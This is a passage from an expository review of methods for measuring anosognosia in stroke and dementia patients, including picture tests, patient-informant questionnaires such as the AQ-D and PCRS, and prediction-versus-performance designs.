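In their 2009 study of 42 patients with left-sided damage, Cocchini and colleagues used both an interview and the VATA-m to find out whether pictures would reveal cases that interviews miss. The table compares the interview results described earlier with the VATA-m results that Simioni and colleagues report. The last row shows the possible range for the whole group, calculated as before.

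| | Interview | VATA-m |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 22 (52%) | 12 (29%) |
| Assessed | 20 | 30 |
| Unaware, among those assessed | 2 (10%) | 12 (40%) |
| Possible rate among all 42 | 5–57% | 29–57% |

A lenient cut-off does not explain the higher rate, because many of the patients the VATA-m identified had moderate or severe unawareness. However, the percentages alone don't show that pictures are more sensitive than an interview in the same person, because ten more patients were assessed with the VATA-m than with the interview. If all ten were unaware, only two cases would remain among the other twenty, which is as many as the interview found.

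Other evidence suggests that the content of the questions matters as well as the pictures. Della Sala and colleagues cite a study by Marcel and colleagues of patients with damage to the right half of the brain, for whom aphasia is rarely an obstacle. About 29% were unaware of their deficit in a general interview, but many more overestimated their abilities when asked about specific actions.

Rates of unawareness on the VATA-m also differed little between the two sides of the brain. In the original study, 12 of 30 patients with left-sided damage (40%) and 14 of 33 with right-sided damage (42%) were unaware. The left-sided figures are identical to those in the table, and the two studies share several researchers, so they probably describe largely the same patients and should not count as independent evidence. The unaware patients had their strokes two to three months before testing, on average.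 Similar rates at that stage are compatible with Babinski's suspicion that anosognosia is more common after right-sided damage, since the difference may be larger in the first days after a stroke.

### The errand choice test

Unlike the VATA-m, the errand choice test requires no informant or rating scale. In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2017) showed pairs of drawings to 73 stroke patients with a weak or paralysed arm. One drawing in each pair showed an action usually done with one hand, and the other showed an action usually done with two. The examiner asked patients which action would be easier for them in their current situation.

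Healthy volunteers provided the reference standard by answering once for themselves and once while imagining that they could not move one arm. For four of the 16 pairs, the table shows the percentage who chose the one-handed action.

| One-handed or two-handed action | As they were | Imagining a paralysed arm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a bucket of water, or put on a T-shirt | 18% | 95% | 77 |
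| Rub one's nose, or clap | 53% | 98% | 45 |
| Comb one's hair, or fold a sheet of paper | 53% | 92% | 39 |
| Switch on the television, or lift a tray with two handles | 89% | 98% | 9 |

Most people find switching on a television easier than lifting a tray whether or not they are paralysed, so that choice reveals little about awareness. The choice between the bucket and the T-shirt is much more informative because the answer reverses when one arm doesn't work. Cocchini and colleagues therefore weighted each pair by the difference between the two percentages. Patients earn a pair's weight each time they choose the one-handed action, for a maximum total of 405. Volunteers who imagined a paralysed arm scored 389 on average, and the researchers set the cut-off for unawareness at 318.

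Two patients failed a check item, such as whether it is easier to drink from a glass or to uproot a bush. Of the remaining 71 patients, 22 (31%) scored below the cut-off. They averaged 236, close to the 241 that healthy volunteers scored when answering for themselves. The other 49 patients averaged 387.

To choose correctly between the bucket and the T-shirt, a patient has to know what each action involves and that one of her arms does not work. A wrong answer alone could come from a gap in either kind of knowledge. The volunteers' answers help distinguish the two, because they show what people choose when they understand the actions and have two working arms. The unaware patients' average matches the volunteers', which suggests that these patients still knew how demanding the actions were but did not take their own paralysis into account. Patients do not separately rate how hard the actions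 are in general, so this conclusion depends on the comparison with the volunteers.

The two groups could have similar averages without making similar choices. A person who chose at random would score about 203, which is also much nearer to 236 than to 387, and would pass both check items a quarter of the time. When 28 of the patients repeated the test one to three days later, their two scores correlated at 0.91. This counts against guessing, because random choices would not be stable, but the wide gap between aware and unaware patients would produce a high correlation even if the unaware patients were inconsistent. Comparing the groups' choices pair by pair would be more convincing.

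Partial weakness is a bigger problem for this test than for the VATA-m. The volunteers imagined an arm that could not move at all, but 9 of the 22 patients below the cut-off had some movement. A patient with a slightly weak arm may be right that putting on a T-shirt is easier for her than carrying a bucket, but the test would still class her as unaware.

The same patients also rated themselves on the two-handed actions of the VATA-m. Eighteen were unaware on both tests, 15 only on the VATA-m and 4 only on the errand choice test. Those four rated their difficulties about as high as their informants did, or higher, but their choices on the errand test suited someone with two good arms. Cocchini and colleagues think such patients are at particular risk of accidents.

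## Questionnaires answered by patient and informant

An examiner can see that an arm is paralysed, but memory loss is noticeable mostly in daily life, when a patient misses an appointment or gets lost in an unfamiliar street. Clinicians measuring unawareness of such problems therefore often question someone who lives with the patient or visits regularly. About half of the dementia instruments that de Ruijter and colleagues counted compare the patient's answers with an informant's. The most widely used is the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia (AQ-D), according to *The Italian Validation of the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Gambina, Valbusa and colleagues, 2015). Migliorelli and colleagues introduced it in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (1995).

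### Scoring the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia

The patient answers 30 questions about how often she has particular problems, scoring each one 0 (never), 1 (rarely), 2 (often) or 3 (always). The informant answers the same questions about her without seeing her answers. The first 22 questions are about memory, orientation and everyday tasks, and the last eight are about changes in mood and behaviour. Each total can range from 0 to 90. The examiner subtracts the patient's total from the informant's, so a positive score means the informant reports more problems than the patient does.

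The table shows some invented answers from a woman with early Alzheimer's disease and her daughter.

| Problem | Patient | Daughter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering dates | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Finding her way in new places | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remembering appointments | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Remembering shopping lists | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Handling money | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feeding herself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More depressed | 2 | 1 | −1 |
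| **These seven items** | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| **All 30 items** | 18 | 45 | 27 |

The woman admits that she sometimes forgets dates and appointments, but her daughter says she always does. The woman also reports more depression than her daughter has noticed. This difference takes a point off her score, although it has nothing to do with whether she knows about her memory loss.

Very different pairs of totals can produce the same discrepancy score. Suppose one patient reports no problems (0) and her husband reports mild ones (32), while another patient reports many problems (40) and his wife reports severe ones (72). Both patients score 32, even though the second patient's total is more than half of his wife's and the first patient's is zero.

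### Cut-offs for the total and for single items

Researchers have used different cutoffs to separate aware from unaware patients. Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024), in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, describe earlier studies that classed patients as unaware if they scored above 32, borderline from 15 to 31 and aware at 14 or below, which leaves a score of exactly 32 unclassified. In their own study of 60 people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment, they classed everyone who scored 14 or more as unaware, and fourteen patients met this criterion. These patients had a mean score of 22 and a lowest score of 16, so at most five can have scored above 32, and the earlier cutoffs would have classed most of the group as borderline.

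Gambina and colleagues instead counted the items on which the informant's rating was at least two points above the patient's, because they considered a one-point gap too small to matter. They classed a patient as anosognosic if there were four or more such gaps among 16 items, mostly about memory and the more complex everyday tasks. The woman in the table has four, for dates, new places, appointments and money. She is therefore anosognosic by this rule and unaware by Tondelli and colleagues' cut-off, but borderline on the older bands.

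The rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. The husband who gave his wife a total of 32 might have answered "rarely" to 28 questions and "often" to two. Only two items would then have a two-point gap, so she would count as aware under the item rule, although her total is more than twice Tondelli and colleagues' cut-off. Ignoring one-point gaps makes sense if they arise because two people mean different things by "rarely", but it works badly for a patient who has many mild problems and denies them all.

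Gambina and colleagues checked the four-item cut-off against the judgement of three neurologists, who had used a four-point interview scale to class 130 Italian patients as aware or unaware. The AUROC was 0.97. The cut-off correctly classified 42 of the 47 unaware patients (89% sensitivity) and 78 of the 83 aware ones (94% specificity).

This cut-off has better support than most, since de Ruijter and colleagues describe the cut-offs for patient-informant questionnaires as mostly arbitrary. But it depends on the neurologists' own threshold. They classed patients as unaware from the second point of their scale upwards, and that point describes someone who admits, sometimes inconsistently, to slight memory trouble. This choice resembles the dispute over grade 1 on the Bisiach scale. If the neurologists had required a complete lack of awareness, the best cut-off on the questionnaire might well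 have been higher.

### Consistency of the answers

The reliability of the AQ-D is usually reported as about 0.90. In the Italian study, Cronbach's alpha was 0.90 for the patients' answers and 0.91 for the caregivers'. Alphas this high mean that people answer the 30 items consistently, but they could also arise if some people habitually chose low answers and others high ones. Each alpha also applies to only one form, and the difference between two reliable totals can be much less reliable than either total.

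There is less evidence that the score stays the same on repetition. Gambina and colleagues report very close agreement between examiners (kappa above 0.88 for every item, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is unsurprising because a questionnaire leaves the examiner little to judge. Parrao, Brockman and colleagues (2017), in *The Structured Interview for Insight and Judgment in Dementia*, reviewed the published evidence for a dozen instruments and rated both the AQ-D's stability over time and its agreement between raters as indeterminate. They list a reliability sample of ten patients, compared with 750 in the main sample.

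The total also mixes different kinds of unawareness. A factor analysis of 170 patients' answers in *Two domains of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* separated unawareness of cognitive problems from unawareness of changes in behaviour. In the Italian study, these two kinds seem to follow different courses as the disease advances. For each of five items, the table shows the percentage of patients with a gap of at least two points.

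| Item | Very mild (59 patients) | Mild (53) | Moderate (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way in new places | 31% | 45% | 56% |
| Remembering shopping lists | 22% | 51% | 44% |
| More rigid about decisions | 22% | 13% | 17% |
| More self-centred | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| More irritable | 15% | 9% | 6% |

Gambina and colleagues suggest that caregivers notice the first changes in behaviour immediately, while patients don't revise how they see themselves. Caregivers may also get used to the irritability and stop reporting it. The later part of the trend is uncertain because the moderate group is so small that one patient makes up 6% of it. Still, a patient could keep the same total score while becoming less unaware of her behaviour and more unaware of her memory problems.

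### The nine-item short form

Asking two people thirty questions may take too long for a busy clinic. In *Abridged Scale for the Screening Anosognosia in Patients With Dementia*, Turró-Garriga, Garre Olmo and colleagues (2014) used data from 352 people with Alzheimer's disease to cut the questionnaire to nine items. Cronbach's alpha fell to 0.79, as expected with fewer items. The short form had an AUROC of 0.95.

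The kappa of 0.80 mentioned earlier measures agreement between this short form and the longer questionnaire it came from, so it does not validate either. If a resentful son exaggerates his mother's forgetfulness, he raises both scores, and they still agree. To find out whether the nine items detect unawareness, researchers would have to compare them with a measure that does not depend on the same informant, such as a clinician's interview with the patient alone.

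### The Patient Competency Rating Scale

Prigatano devised the Patient Competency Rating Scale (PCRS) for people with brain injuries, and researchers now also use it in dementia. Kolakowsky-Hayner explains the scoring in *The Patient Competency Rating Scale* (2010). The patient rates how well he can do each of 30 things, from 1 (can't do) to 5 (can do with ease), for a total between 30 and 150. A relative or clinician rates him on the same items. Because high ratings here mean ability rather than trouble, the examiner subtracts the informant's total from the patient's. A positive score again means that the patient rates himself more favourably than the informant does.

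Studies have calculated the discrepancy in three ways:

- They compare the two totals, or the average ratings.
- They count the items on which the patient's rating is higher, lower or the same, and classify the patient by the largest count.
- They calculate the size of the gap on each item.

These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same patient. Suppose a man with a head injury and his wife both rate him 4 on 20 items. On five items about his temper and how he gets on with people, he gives himself 5 and she gives him 2. On five physical tasks, he gives himself 3 and she gives him 4. His total is 120 and hers is 110, a modest difference of 10. The counting method classes him as accurate, because the items on which they agree outnumber those he rates higher than she does and those he rates lower. The item-by-item gaps show that he sees no difficulty with his temper, while his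 wife sees a great deal.

There is more evidence that scores are stable over time for the PCRS than for the AQ-D. Kolakowsky-Hayner cites one study in which repeated ratings correlated at 0.97 for patients and 0.92 for relatives, and another that found a one-week reliability of 0.85 for patients with traumatic brain injury.

Ratings from healthy people and their informants give an idea of what counts as a normal score. Among 28 healthy Spanish volunteers, the average self-rating was 144 and the average informant rating was 145. *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit on dementia caregiver distress* (Eslami-Amirabadi, Scheffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference among 42 healthy older adults, who rated themselves an average of 5.3 points lower than their study partners rated them (standard deviation 8.6). The participants' modesty or their partners'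 politeness could explain this gap.

Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues then tested 163 people with various forms of dementia and related brain diseases. Using a published cut-off of 20 points, they counted a patient as having anosognosia if her self-rating was more than 20 points above or below her informant's. This cut-off is stricter for positive scores because the healthy average is −5.3. A score of +20 lies 3.0 standard deviations above that average, while −20 lies 1.7 below it.

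Of the 57 patients beyond the cut-off, 48 rated themselves as more able than their informants did, and nine as less able. Those nine may have been depressed or known about difficulties their informants had missed. Because they were not unaware of their deficits in the usual sense, 48 is a better count of unaware patients than 57. None of the healthy volunteers scored above +20.

Negative scores are common on the AQ-D too. Nine of Tondelli and colleagues' 60 patients scored below −14. In the Italian study, about a third of the aware patients rated at least one of their problems as worse than their caregivers did, and those who did so on more items tended to be more depressed. A patient who is unaware of some deficits but too pessimistic about others could therefore score close to zero.

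### The informant as reference standard

Both questionnaires depend on the informant being right. Kolakowsky-Hayner reports that the PCRS's developers acknowledged that nobody had validated this assumption. De Ruijter and colleagues point out that a discrepancy score cannot distinguish a patient who overestimates her abilities from an informant who underestimates them.

Gambina and colleagues found that AQ-D scores correlated with caregivers' anxiety (0.32) and depression (0.33). In a regression analysis, caregiver burden had a significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.23, but anxiety and depression did not. The evidence for burden is weaker than reported, because the t-value of 1.85 would normally give a p-value of about 0.07 in a sample of this size, not the reported 0.046.

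It is also unclear what causes the association. Burden was higher when patients were more impaired and when caregivers spent more hours a day helping them. An exhausted wife may exaggerate her husband's problems, or she may be exhausted because his problems are serious and he refuses help with them. If the second explanation is right, correcting her ratings for burden would remove part of what the questionnaire should measure. *Detecting Anosognosia from the Prodromal Stage of Alzheimer's Disease* supports this possibility. Adding the caregiver's level of burden to a short patient-informant questionnaire with six items on cognition raised the AUROC for detecting anosognosia to 0.94. Burden would be unlikely to improve detection if it only distorted the answers.

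A harder problem arises when the same person supplies both measures in a correlation. Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues report that each extra point of discrepancy on the PCRS was associated with 0.21 more points on a 60-point scale of caregiver distress. But the informant who rated the patient's abilities also rated the distress, so a pessimistic informant would raise both scores even if the patient were fully aware.

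The patient's mood provides another example. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Verhülsdonk and colleagues of 47 people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients with higher AQ-D scores were more depressed according to their informants, but not according to themselves. The AQ-D includes questions about depression and crying, so an informant who sees a patient as depressed raises both the AQ-D score and the informant-rated depression score. The patients' own mood ratings aren't a neutral check either, because people who are unaware of their memory loss may also be unaware of their depression.

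Informants may also apply different standards to different people. In *Patient Competency Rating Scale-Brazilian Revised Version (PCRS-R-BR)*, Zimmermann, Pontes and colleagues (2021) found that informants rated healthy women as more competent than healthy men. Perhaps the women were better at the listed activities. If they were not, discrepancy scores would make a man look less aware than a woman with the same abilities and self-ratings.

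### What informants see and what they miss

Patients and informants disagree about what the patient can do, even when they see each other every day. Becker, Solbrig and colleagues (2022), in *Divergence Between Informant and Self-Ratings of Activities of Daily Living Impairments*, gave a ten-item questionnaire on everyday activities to 150 people with Parkinson's disease and their informants. About 79% of the informants were spouses, and 88% of those who answered the question saw the patient daily. Only 29% of the pairs had the same total score. Agreement on single items ranged from a kappa of 0.27 for skills and hobbies to 0.61 for travelling. For hobbies, 39% of informants but only 14% of patients reported a difficulty.

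Most of these patients had no dementia, and among those 137 the kappas were still only 0.24 to 0.57. Some of the 137 may have been mildly unaware of their difficulties, but ordinary disagreement probably accounts for much of the gap. A wife may think her husband has given up woodwork because he can't do it any more, when in fact he has lost interest. The same disagreement would look like anosognosia if he had dementia.

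Informants who see less of the patient have less evidence for their answers, so Parrao and colleagues set minimum requirements in their study of 124 people with Alzheimer's disease. For the previous six months, an informant had to have been responsible for the patient, or in contact at least twice a week and for at least four hours a week. Informants also had to score at least 24 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief test of cognition. This is sensible because many informants are elderly spouses who may have memory problems of their own. The contact requirement is lenient, since somebody who visits for four hours a week misses almost everything the patient does, but 62% of the informants lived with the patient and another 15% had daily contact.

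On the PCRS forms for relatives and clinicians, informants state how well they know the patient, according to Kolakowsky-Hayner. An examiner can then treat answers from a relative who doesn't know the patient well with more caution, but this does not correct the score.

Informants are worth asking despite these faults. Gambina and colleagues argue that comparing a patient's self-ratings with her test results shows how well she judges her performance on the test, not whether she understands her difficulties in daily life. For example, a man may do badly on a memory test but write every appointment on a calendar and never miss one. If he says he has no trouble with appointments, he is right and his wife can confirm it, but comparing his answer with his test score would make him look unaware. Informants can also report on irritability or poor judgement with money over many months, which no short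 test covers well.

There is some evidence that informants' reports are accurate. Cacciamani and colleagues cite a study by Cacchione and colleagues in which informants' ratings predicted patients' actual cognitive decline. The ratings were better than chance even when the informant was not the spouse, lived elsewhere or spoke to the patient less than daily, but a reference standard needs to be more accurate than that. Gambina and colleagues found a correlation of −0.33 between caregivers' AQ-D ratings and patients' scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and Parrao and colleagues found −0.41 between that test and informants' ratings of everyday activities. Informants' answers are therefore related to the patient's condition, but the test scores account for only 11% and 17% of the variation in them. The rest must be partly error and partly the effect of things the test does not measure,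 such as habits and help at home, and the correlations cannot show how much is due to each.

Gambina and colleagues recommend measuring the caregiver's stress whenever clinicians use the AQ-D. Asking a second informant, as in the VATA-m, would also help. Two relatives who live together may have the same mistaken view of the patient, so a clinician or day-centre worker would be a more independent second informant.

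### Choosing among dozens of questionnaires

In 2020, de Ruijter and colleagues searched mainly one database and found 49 instruments in 46 articles. A year later, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues, in *Measuring Awareness in People With Dementia*, searched six databases, screened 30,634 articles and found 76 measures. Questionnaires for patient and informant were the most common kind in both reviews. The 25 in de Ruijter and colleagues' review ranged from 9 to 108 items, and only 10 came with any figures on reliability or validity. Alexander and colleagues judged that researchers had developed and validated 30 of the 76 measures for people with dementia, but had designed few of them for general use in clinics.

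Alexander and colleagues called for a new tool, centred on the individual patient, that could guide decisions about health and care. De Ruijter and colleagues instead recommended two existing instruments, the nine-item version of the AQ-D and the Clinical Insight Rating Scale, the short interview mentioned earlier. They considered the full AQ-D the strongest of the patient-informant questionnaires but too long for routine use. They chose none of the 14 prediction-performance instruments because they wanted something quick that covered several areas of life.

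## Predicting a performance and then attempting it

An examiner who has no suitable informant can compare the patient's own estimates with her test score instead. The patient predicts how well she will do, takes the test, and then estimates how well she did. Clinicians use this sequence mostly to study memory and movement, and researchers also use it with AI coding agents.

Suppose an examiner tells a woman with early Alzheimer's disease that he will read out ten words and ask her to repeat as many as she can. She predicts she will remember eight. She recalls three, and when the examiner asks how many she got, she says four.

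| Comparison | Gap | What researchers usually take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction minus result | 8 − 3 = 5 words | She did not know beforehand how poor her memory is |
| Later estimate minus result | 4 − 3 = 1 word | She noticed most of the failure |
| Prediction minus later estimate | 8 − 4 = 4 words | The attempt changed her opinion |

She overestimated her score by 50% of the maximum before the test and by 10% after it. If she had still said eight afterwards, both overestimates would have been 50%.

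The woman's accurate estimate after the test is weaker evidence of awareness than it looks, because she only has to remember roughly how many words she said aloud. She may not realise that three is a poor result. The examiner would learn more by asking her to predict her score on a second list. If she now predicts four, she has learned something from the first list, but if she predicts eight again, she noticed how few words she recalled and did not use that to revise her prediction.

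### Intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness

The usual names for these abilities come from rehabilitation after head injury. Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, divided awareness into three types:

- Intellectual awareness is knowing that a function is impaired and understanding what this means in practice.
- Emergent awareness is recognising a problem when it occurs.
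- Anticipatory awareness is knowing before an attempt that one will have difficulty.

*Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* describes the scheme as a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base and anticipatory awareness at the top.

Crosson and colleagues wanted to know which methods a patient could use to compensate for a deficit. A man who expects to forget what to buy can write a list before he leaves home. If he notices the problem only at the shop, he can still phone his wife. If he never notices it, somebody else has to give him a list.

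In the word-list example, the woman's prediction of eight suggests poor anticipatory awareness, and her estimate of four suggests some emergent awareness. Neither number measures intellectual awareness. She might say that her memory is bad and still predict eight, because predicting a score also requires her to work out how a bad memory will affect this particular test.

Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy does not capture the complexity of patients' symptoms. They separated the knowledge a person has before a task from the awareness that becomes active while she performs it. In their model, knowledge and beliefs interact with the demands of the task and its context, so a patient might monitor herself well while dressing and badly while cooking. She could also notice every mistake without ever concluding that she has a deficit, which would be hard to explain if emergent awareness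 depended on intellectual awareness.

Later authors disagree about how to classify anticipatory awareness. *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury* groups it with emergent awareness as "online awareness" and contrasts both with stored knowledge, which the researchers measured partly with the Patient Competency Rating Scale. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* equates anticipatory awareness with stored knowledge and treats a patient-informant discrepancy as a measure of it. The same questionnaire score would therefore count as evidence about anticipatory awareness under the second classification but not under the first.

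Writers on stroke use the terms differently again. Beccherle and colleagues apply "intellectual awareness" to patients who recognise in general terms that they have had a stroke but still say they can move after trying and failing. Such patients barely meet Crosson and colleagues' definition, which requires them to know which function is impaired. Beccherle and colleagues also count predictions about recovery as anticipatory awareness, although a patient can know exactly what she cannot do now and still be too optimistic about her recovery. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check what the patients did as well as which term each study uses.

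### Two-handed actions before and after an attempt

In *Anosognosia for plegia*, Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) applied the design to paralysis. They studied 64 stroke patients, 22 with left-brain damage and 42 with right-brain damage. The average time since the stroke was 79 days in the left-brain group and 56 days in the right-brain group.

The examiner asked the patient how well she could do a task, such as tying a knot, in her present state compared with her normal ability. She answered "ten" if she could do it as well as usual and "nought" if she could not do it at all. So a woman who had always been clumsy with knots could still answer "ten" if her ability had not changed.

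According to Beccherle and colleagues, patients overestimate their ability when they rate it at least five points higher than the examiner does. Marcel and colleagues asked patients to explain how they would carry out the actions for which they had overrated their ability. The patients then attempted three two-handed tasks and rated their ability again.

*Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* lists the rates of unawareness, which depend heavily on what the question was about.

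| Unaware of | Left-sided damage | Right-sided damage | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of the arm | 0 of 22 | 12 of 42 (29%) | 19% |
| Paralysis of the leg | 2 of 22 (9%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 22% |
| Effects on everyday activities | 3 of 22 (14%) | 22 of 42 (52%) | 39% |

Twenty-two patients with right-sided damage misjudged everyday activities, but only 12 in the whole group failed to acknowledge their paralysed arm, so at least ten of the 22 must have acknowledged it. Marcel and colleagues concluded that unawareness of the consequences of paralysis is linked to unawareness of the paralysis itself, but is more widespread and lasts longer.

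Some patients who had denied their paralysis in the interview did not notice when their attempts to move failed. Others noticed but quickly forgot, and seemed unable to update their long-term knowledge of their bodies. This second group had emergent awareness without lasting intellectual awareness, which supports Toglia and Kirk's objection to the hierarchy.

A drop in the second rating is harder to interpret. Anyone's ratings on an eleven-point scale vary a little between occasions. Because patients attempted actions they had rated unusually high, some ratings would have fallen the second time even if they had learned nothing. To separate this effect from learning, an examiner could have some patients rate the same actions twice without an attempt in between.

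Marcel and colleagues also asked patients how well the examiner could tie a knot, compared with his usual ability, if he were in the patient's present state. Some patients with right-sided damage rated themselves higher than they rated the examiner. A woman who rates herself at 8 and the examiner at 1 evidently knows that tying a knot normally takes two hands and that someone in her condition has only one that works, so misunderstanding the task could not explain her answer about herself. Marcel and colleagues call this split awareness. However, Berti and colleagues had used a similar procedure in 1996 and found no difference between answers to the two forms of the question, so it is unclear how common the split is.

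The patients' explanations support the same conclusion. Some were what one would expect from people who did not know they were paralysed, but others were bizarre and, according to Marcel and colleagues, implied some awareness of the paralysis.

A general habit of giving high ratings probably does not explain the results. The patients also estimated their performance on tests of verbal fluency and short-term memory, before and after taking them, and did not generally overestimate these abilities.

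The full procedure is long for a hospital ward, so Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner (2005), in *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia*, looked for the questions that best identified patients who consistently overestimated themselves. Questions about two-handed actions identified them better than questions about actions that need both legs. Five questions, three about hands and two about legs, had both sensitivity and specificity above 80%. The researchers suggested one question of each kind for a quick bedside check, and five about hands and two about legs for research. They advised examiners to keep asking the usual questions about paralysis, because the two sets detect different kinds of unawareness.

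Predictions tend to agree with interviews. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, patients with anosognosia predicted much better performance on two-handed actions than patients who knew they were paralysed. Across both groups, predictions correlated at 0.59 with scores on Feinberg's awareness scale, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the predictions unexplained.

### An overall prediction and a judgement for each item

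Memory researchers can ask for one prediction about a whole test or a separate judgement about each item. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* describes two common kinds of item judgement. In a judgement of learning, a person says how likely she is to remember something she has just studied. In a feeling-of-knowing judgement, she says how likely she is to recognise an answer she has failed to recall. In *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer’s disease*, Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues (2018) found 21 studies that tested Alzheimer's patients with these or similar tasks, including overall predictions.

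Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues (2007), in *Objective Metamemory Testing Captures Awareness of Deficit in Alzheimer’s Disease*, used both methods with the same 24 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy older adults. An examiner read out five obscure facts, such as the name of the man who supposedly killed Jesse James. Participants predicted how many of the five they would get right if they could choose from eight answers. Then they read each question and said "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether they would know the answer, before seeing the choices. They went through the same five facts four times, without learning which answers were right, and once more after 15 to 20 minutes.

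The researchers limited the scale to three steps so that patients could use it properly. They trained the patients with questions such as whether it would rain in three weeks, where the right answer is "maybe".

Two invented patients show how the methods can disagree.

| Fact | Patient A's judgement | A's answer | Patient B's judgement | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | wrong | yes | right |
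| 2 | yes | wrong | yes | right |
| 3 | maybe | right | maybe | wrong |
| 4 | maybe | right | no | wrong |
| 5 | no | right | no | wrong |
| **Overall prediction and result** | predicts 3 | 3 right | predicts 5 | 2 right |
| **Overall gap** | 0 | | +0.6 | |
| **Item gap** | 0 | | +0.1 | |
| **Gamma** | −1 | | +1 | |

The overall gap is the predicted number of right answers minus the actual number, divided by five. For the item gap, Cosentino and colleagues counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, then subtracted the share of right answers from the average judgement. Patient B's judgements average 0.5 and she gets 40% right, so her item gap is 0.1.

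Gamma measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one, ignoring pairs with the same judgement. It equals (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the right answer had the more confident judgement and D is the number in which the wrong answer did. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is chance. Patient A was more confident in the wrong answer in all six pairs, which gives a gamma of −1, while Patient B was more confident in the right answer in all six, which gives 1.

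Gamma makes predictions look better than the AUROC does when there are many ties. In the earlier example of ten programming tasks, the original predictions had an AUROC of 0.80, which corresponds to 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their gamma, which leaves out the eight ties, is (16 − 1) / 17 = 0.88. Ties are frequent when there are only three possible judgements.

Patient A's errors cancel out, so her total is perfect even though she made five poor judgements. Patient B could have an outdated opinion of her memory but a good sense of what she has just learned. She makes the overall prediction before she sees any question, so she has to rely on a general belief about herself. When she reads a question, she can try to remember the fact and notice whether anything comes to mind.

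Before the memory tests, Cosentino and colleagues interviewed the patients about their memory, and two neuropsychologists rated their awareness from 1 to 5. The raters agreed closely (0.90). The researchers classed 15 patients as aware and nine as relatively unaware.

| Average score for memory of facts | Healthy adults | Aware patients | Unaware patients | Correlation with rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
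| Overall gap | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Item gap | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Gamma | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Only gamma's correlation with rated awareness was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to establish that gamma is the better measure, since correlations of 0.46 and −0.30 are similar in strength. The methods do measure different things. Among the patients, the overall gap and gamma correlated at only 0.11, so a patient who expected too high a total was not much more or less likely to misjudge particular facts.

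A spatial memory test, in which participants had to remember where five designs were hidden on a grid, gave the opposite result. The overall gap correlated with rated awareness (−0.50), but gamma did not (−0.03). The researchers could not calculate gamma for six participants, whose judgements or results did not vary. The overall gap also correlated with the number of designs remembered (−0.78). It may therefore partly reflect poor memory, because patients who remember least have the most room to overestimate.

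The groups differed most clearly in how they used earlier attempts. Cosentino and colleagues calculated a gamma correlation between patients' judgements and their results for the same facts in the previous round. It averaged 0.73 for the aware patients and 0.03 for the unaware ones, and correlated with rated awareness at 0.71. By the last round, the unaware patients predicted, on average, one more correct answer than they had just achieved. When they could not answer correctly, they were also less likely than the aware patients to say "don't know" and more likely to pick a wrong answer. Cosentino and colleagues suspect that the unaware patients did not notice their errors, but acknowledge that the patients may have noticed them and then forgotten.

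### Unfamiliar tests, old self-images and forgotten failures

A prediction can be wrong for reasons other than unawareness of a deficit. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that patients may find it hard to judge themselves on an unfamiliar test. Few people know how many words from a list of ten they would normally remember. Cosentino and colleagues cite evidence that healthy adults are also overconfident on the first round of a learning task and become underconfident with practice. An examiner therefore needs healthy people's predictions for comparison, and a practice round helps show patients what the task involves.

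The choice of test can also change who appears aware. *Awareness of Memory Deficits in Early Stage Huntington's Disease* (Cleret de Langavant, Fénelon and colleagues, 2013) compared 46 patients' ratings of their own memory with their results on two memory tests. The table shows the correlations for one score from each test.

| | Free recall, on a test that controls how patients learn the words | Recognition, on an ordinary word list |
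|---|---|---|
| Early stage (25 patients) | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Later stage (21 patients) | −0.02 | 0.45 |

A researcher using only the free-recall score would conclude that patients lose awareness as the disease advances, while one using only the recognition score would conclude that they gain it. Cleret de Langavant and colleagues favour the free-recall test because it suits patients with poor attention. Their argument is reasonable, but the groups are small and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

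Patients may also base their predictions on their past abilities. According to Cacciamani and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects recent memories and spares older knowledge about oneself, so a patient's picture of her abilities can stay as it was before the illness. Researchers call this the "petrified self". The woman who predicts eight words may be accurately describing her memory of ten years ago. If so, her prediction is wrong because she hasn't updated her opinion of herself, and she may still be able to notice mistakes.

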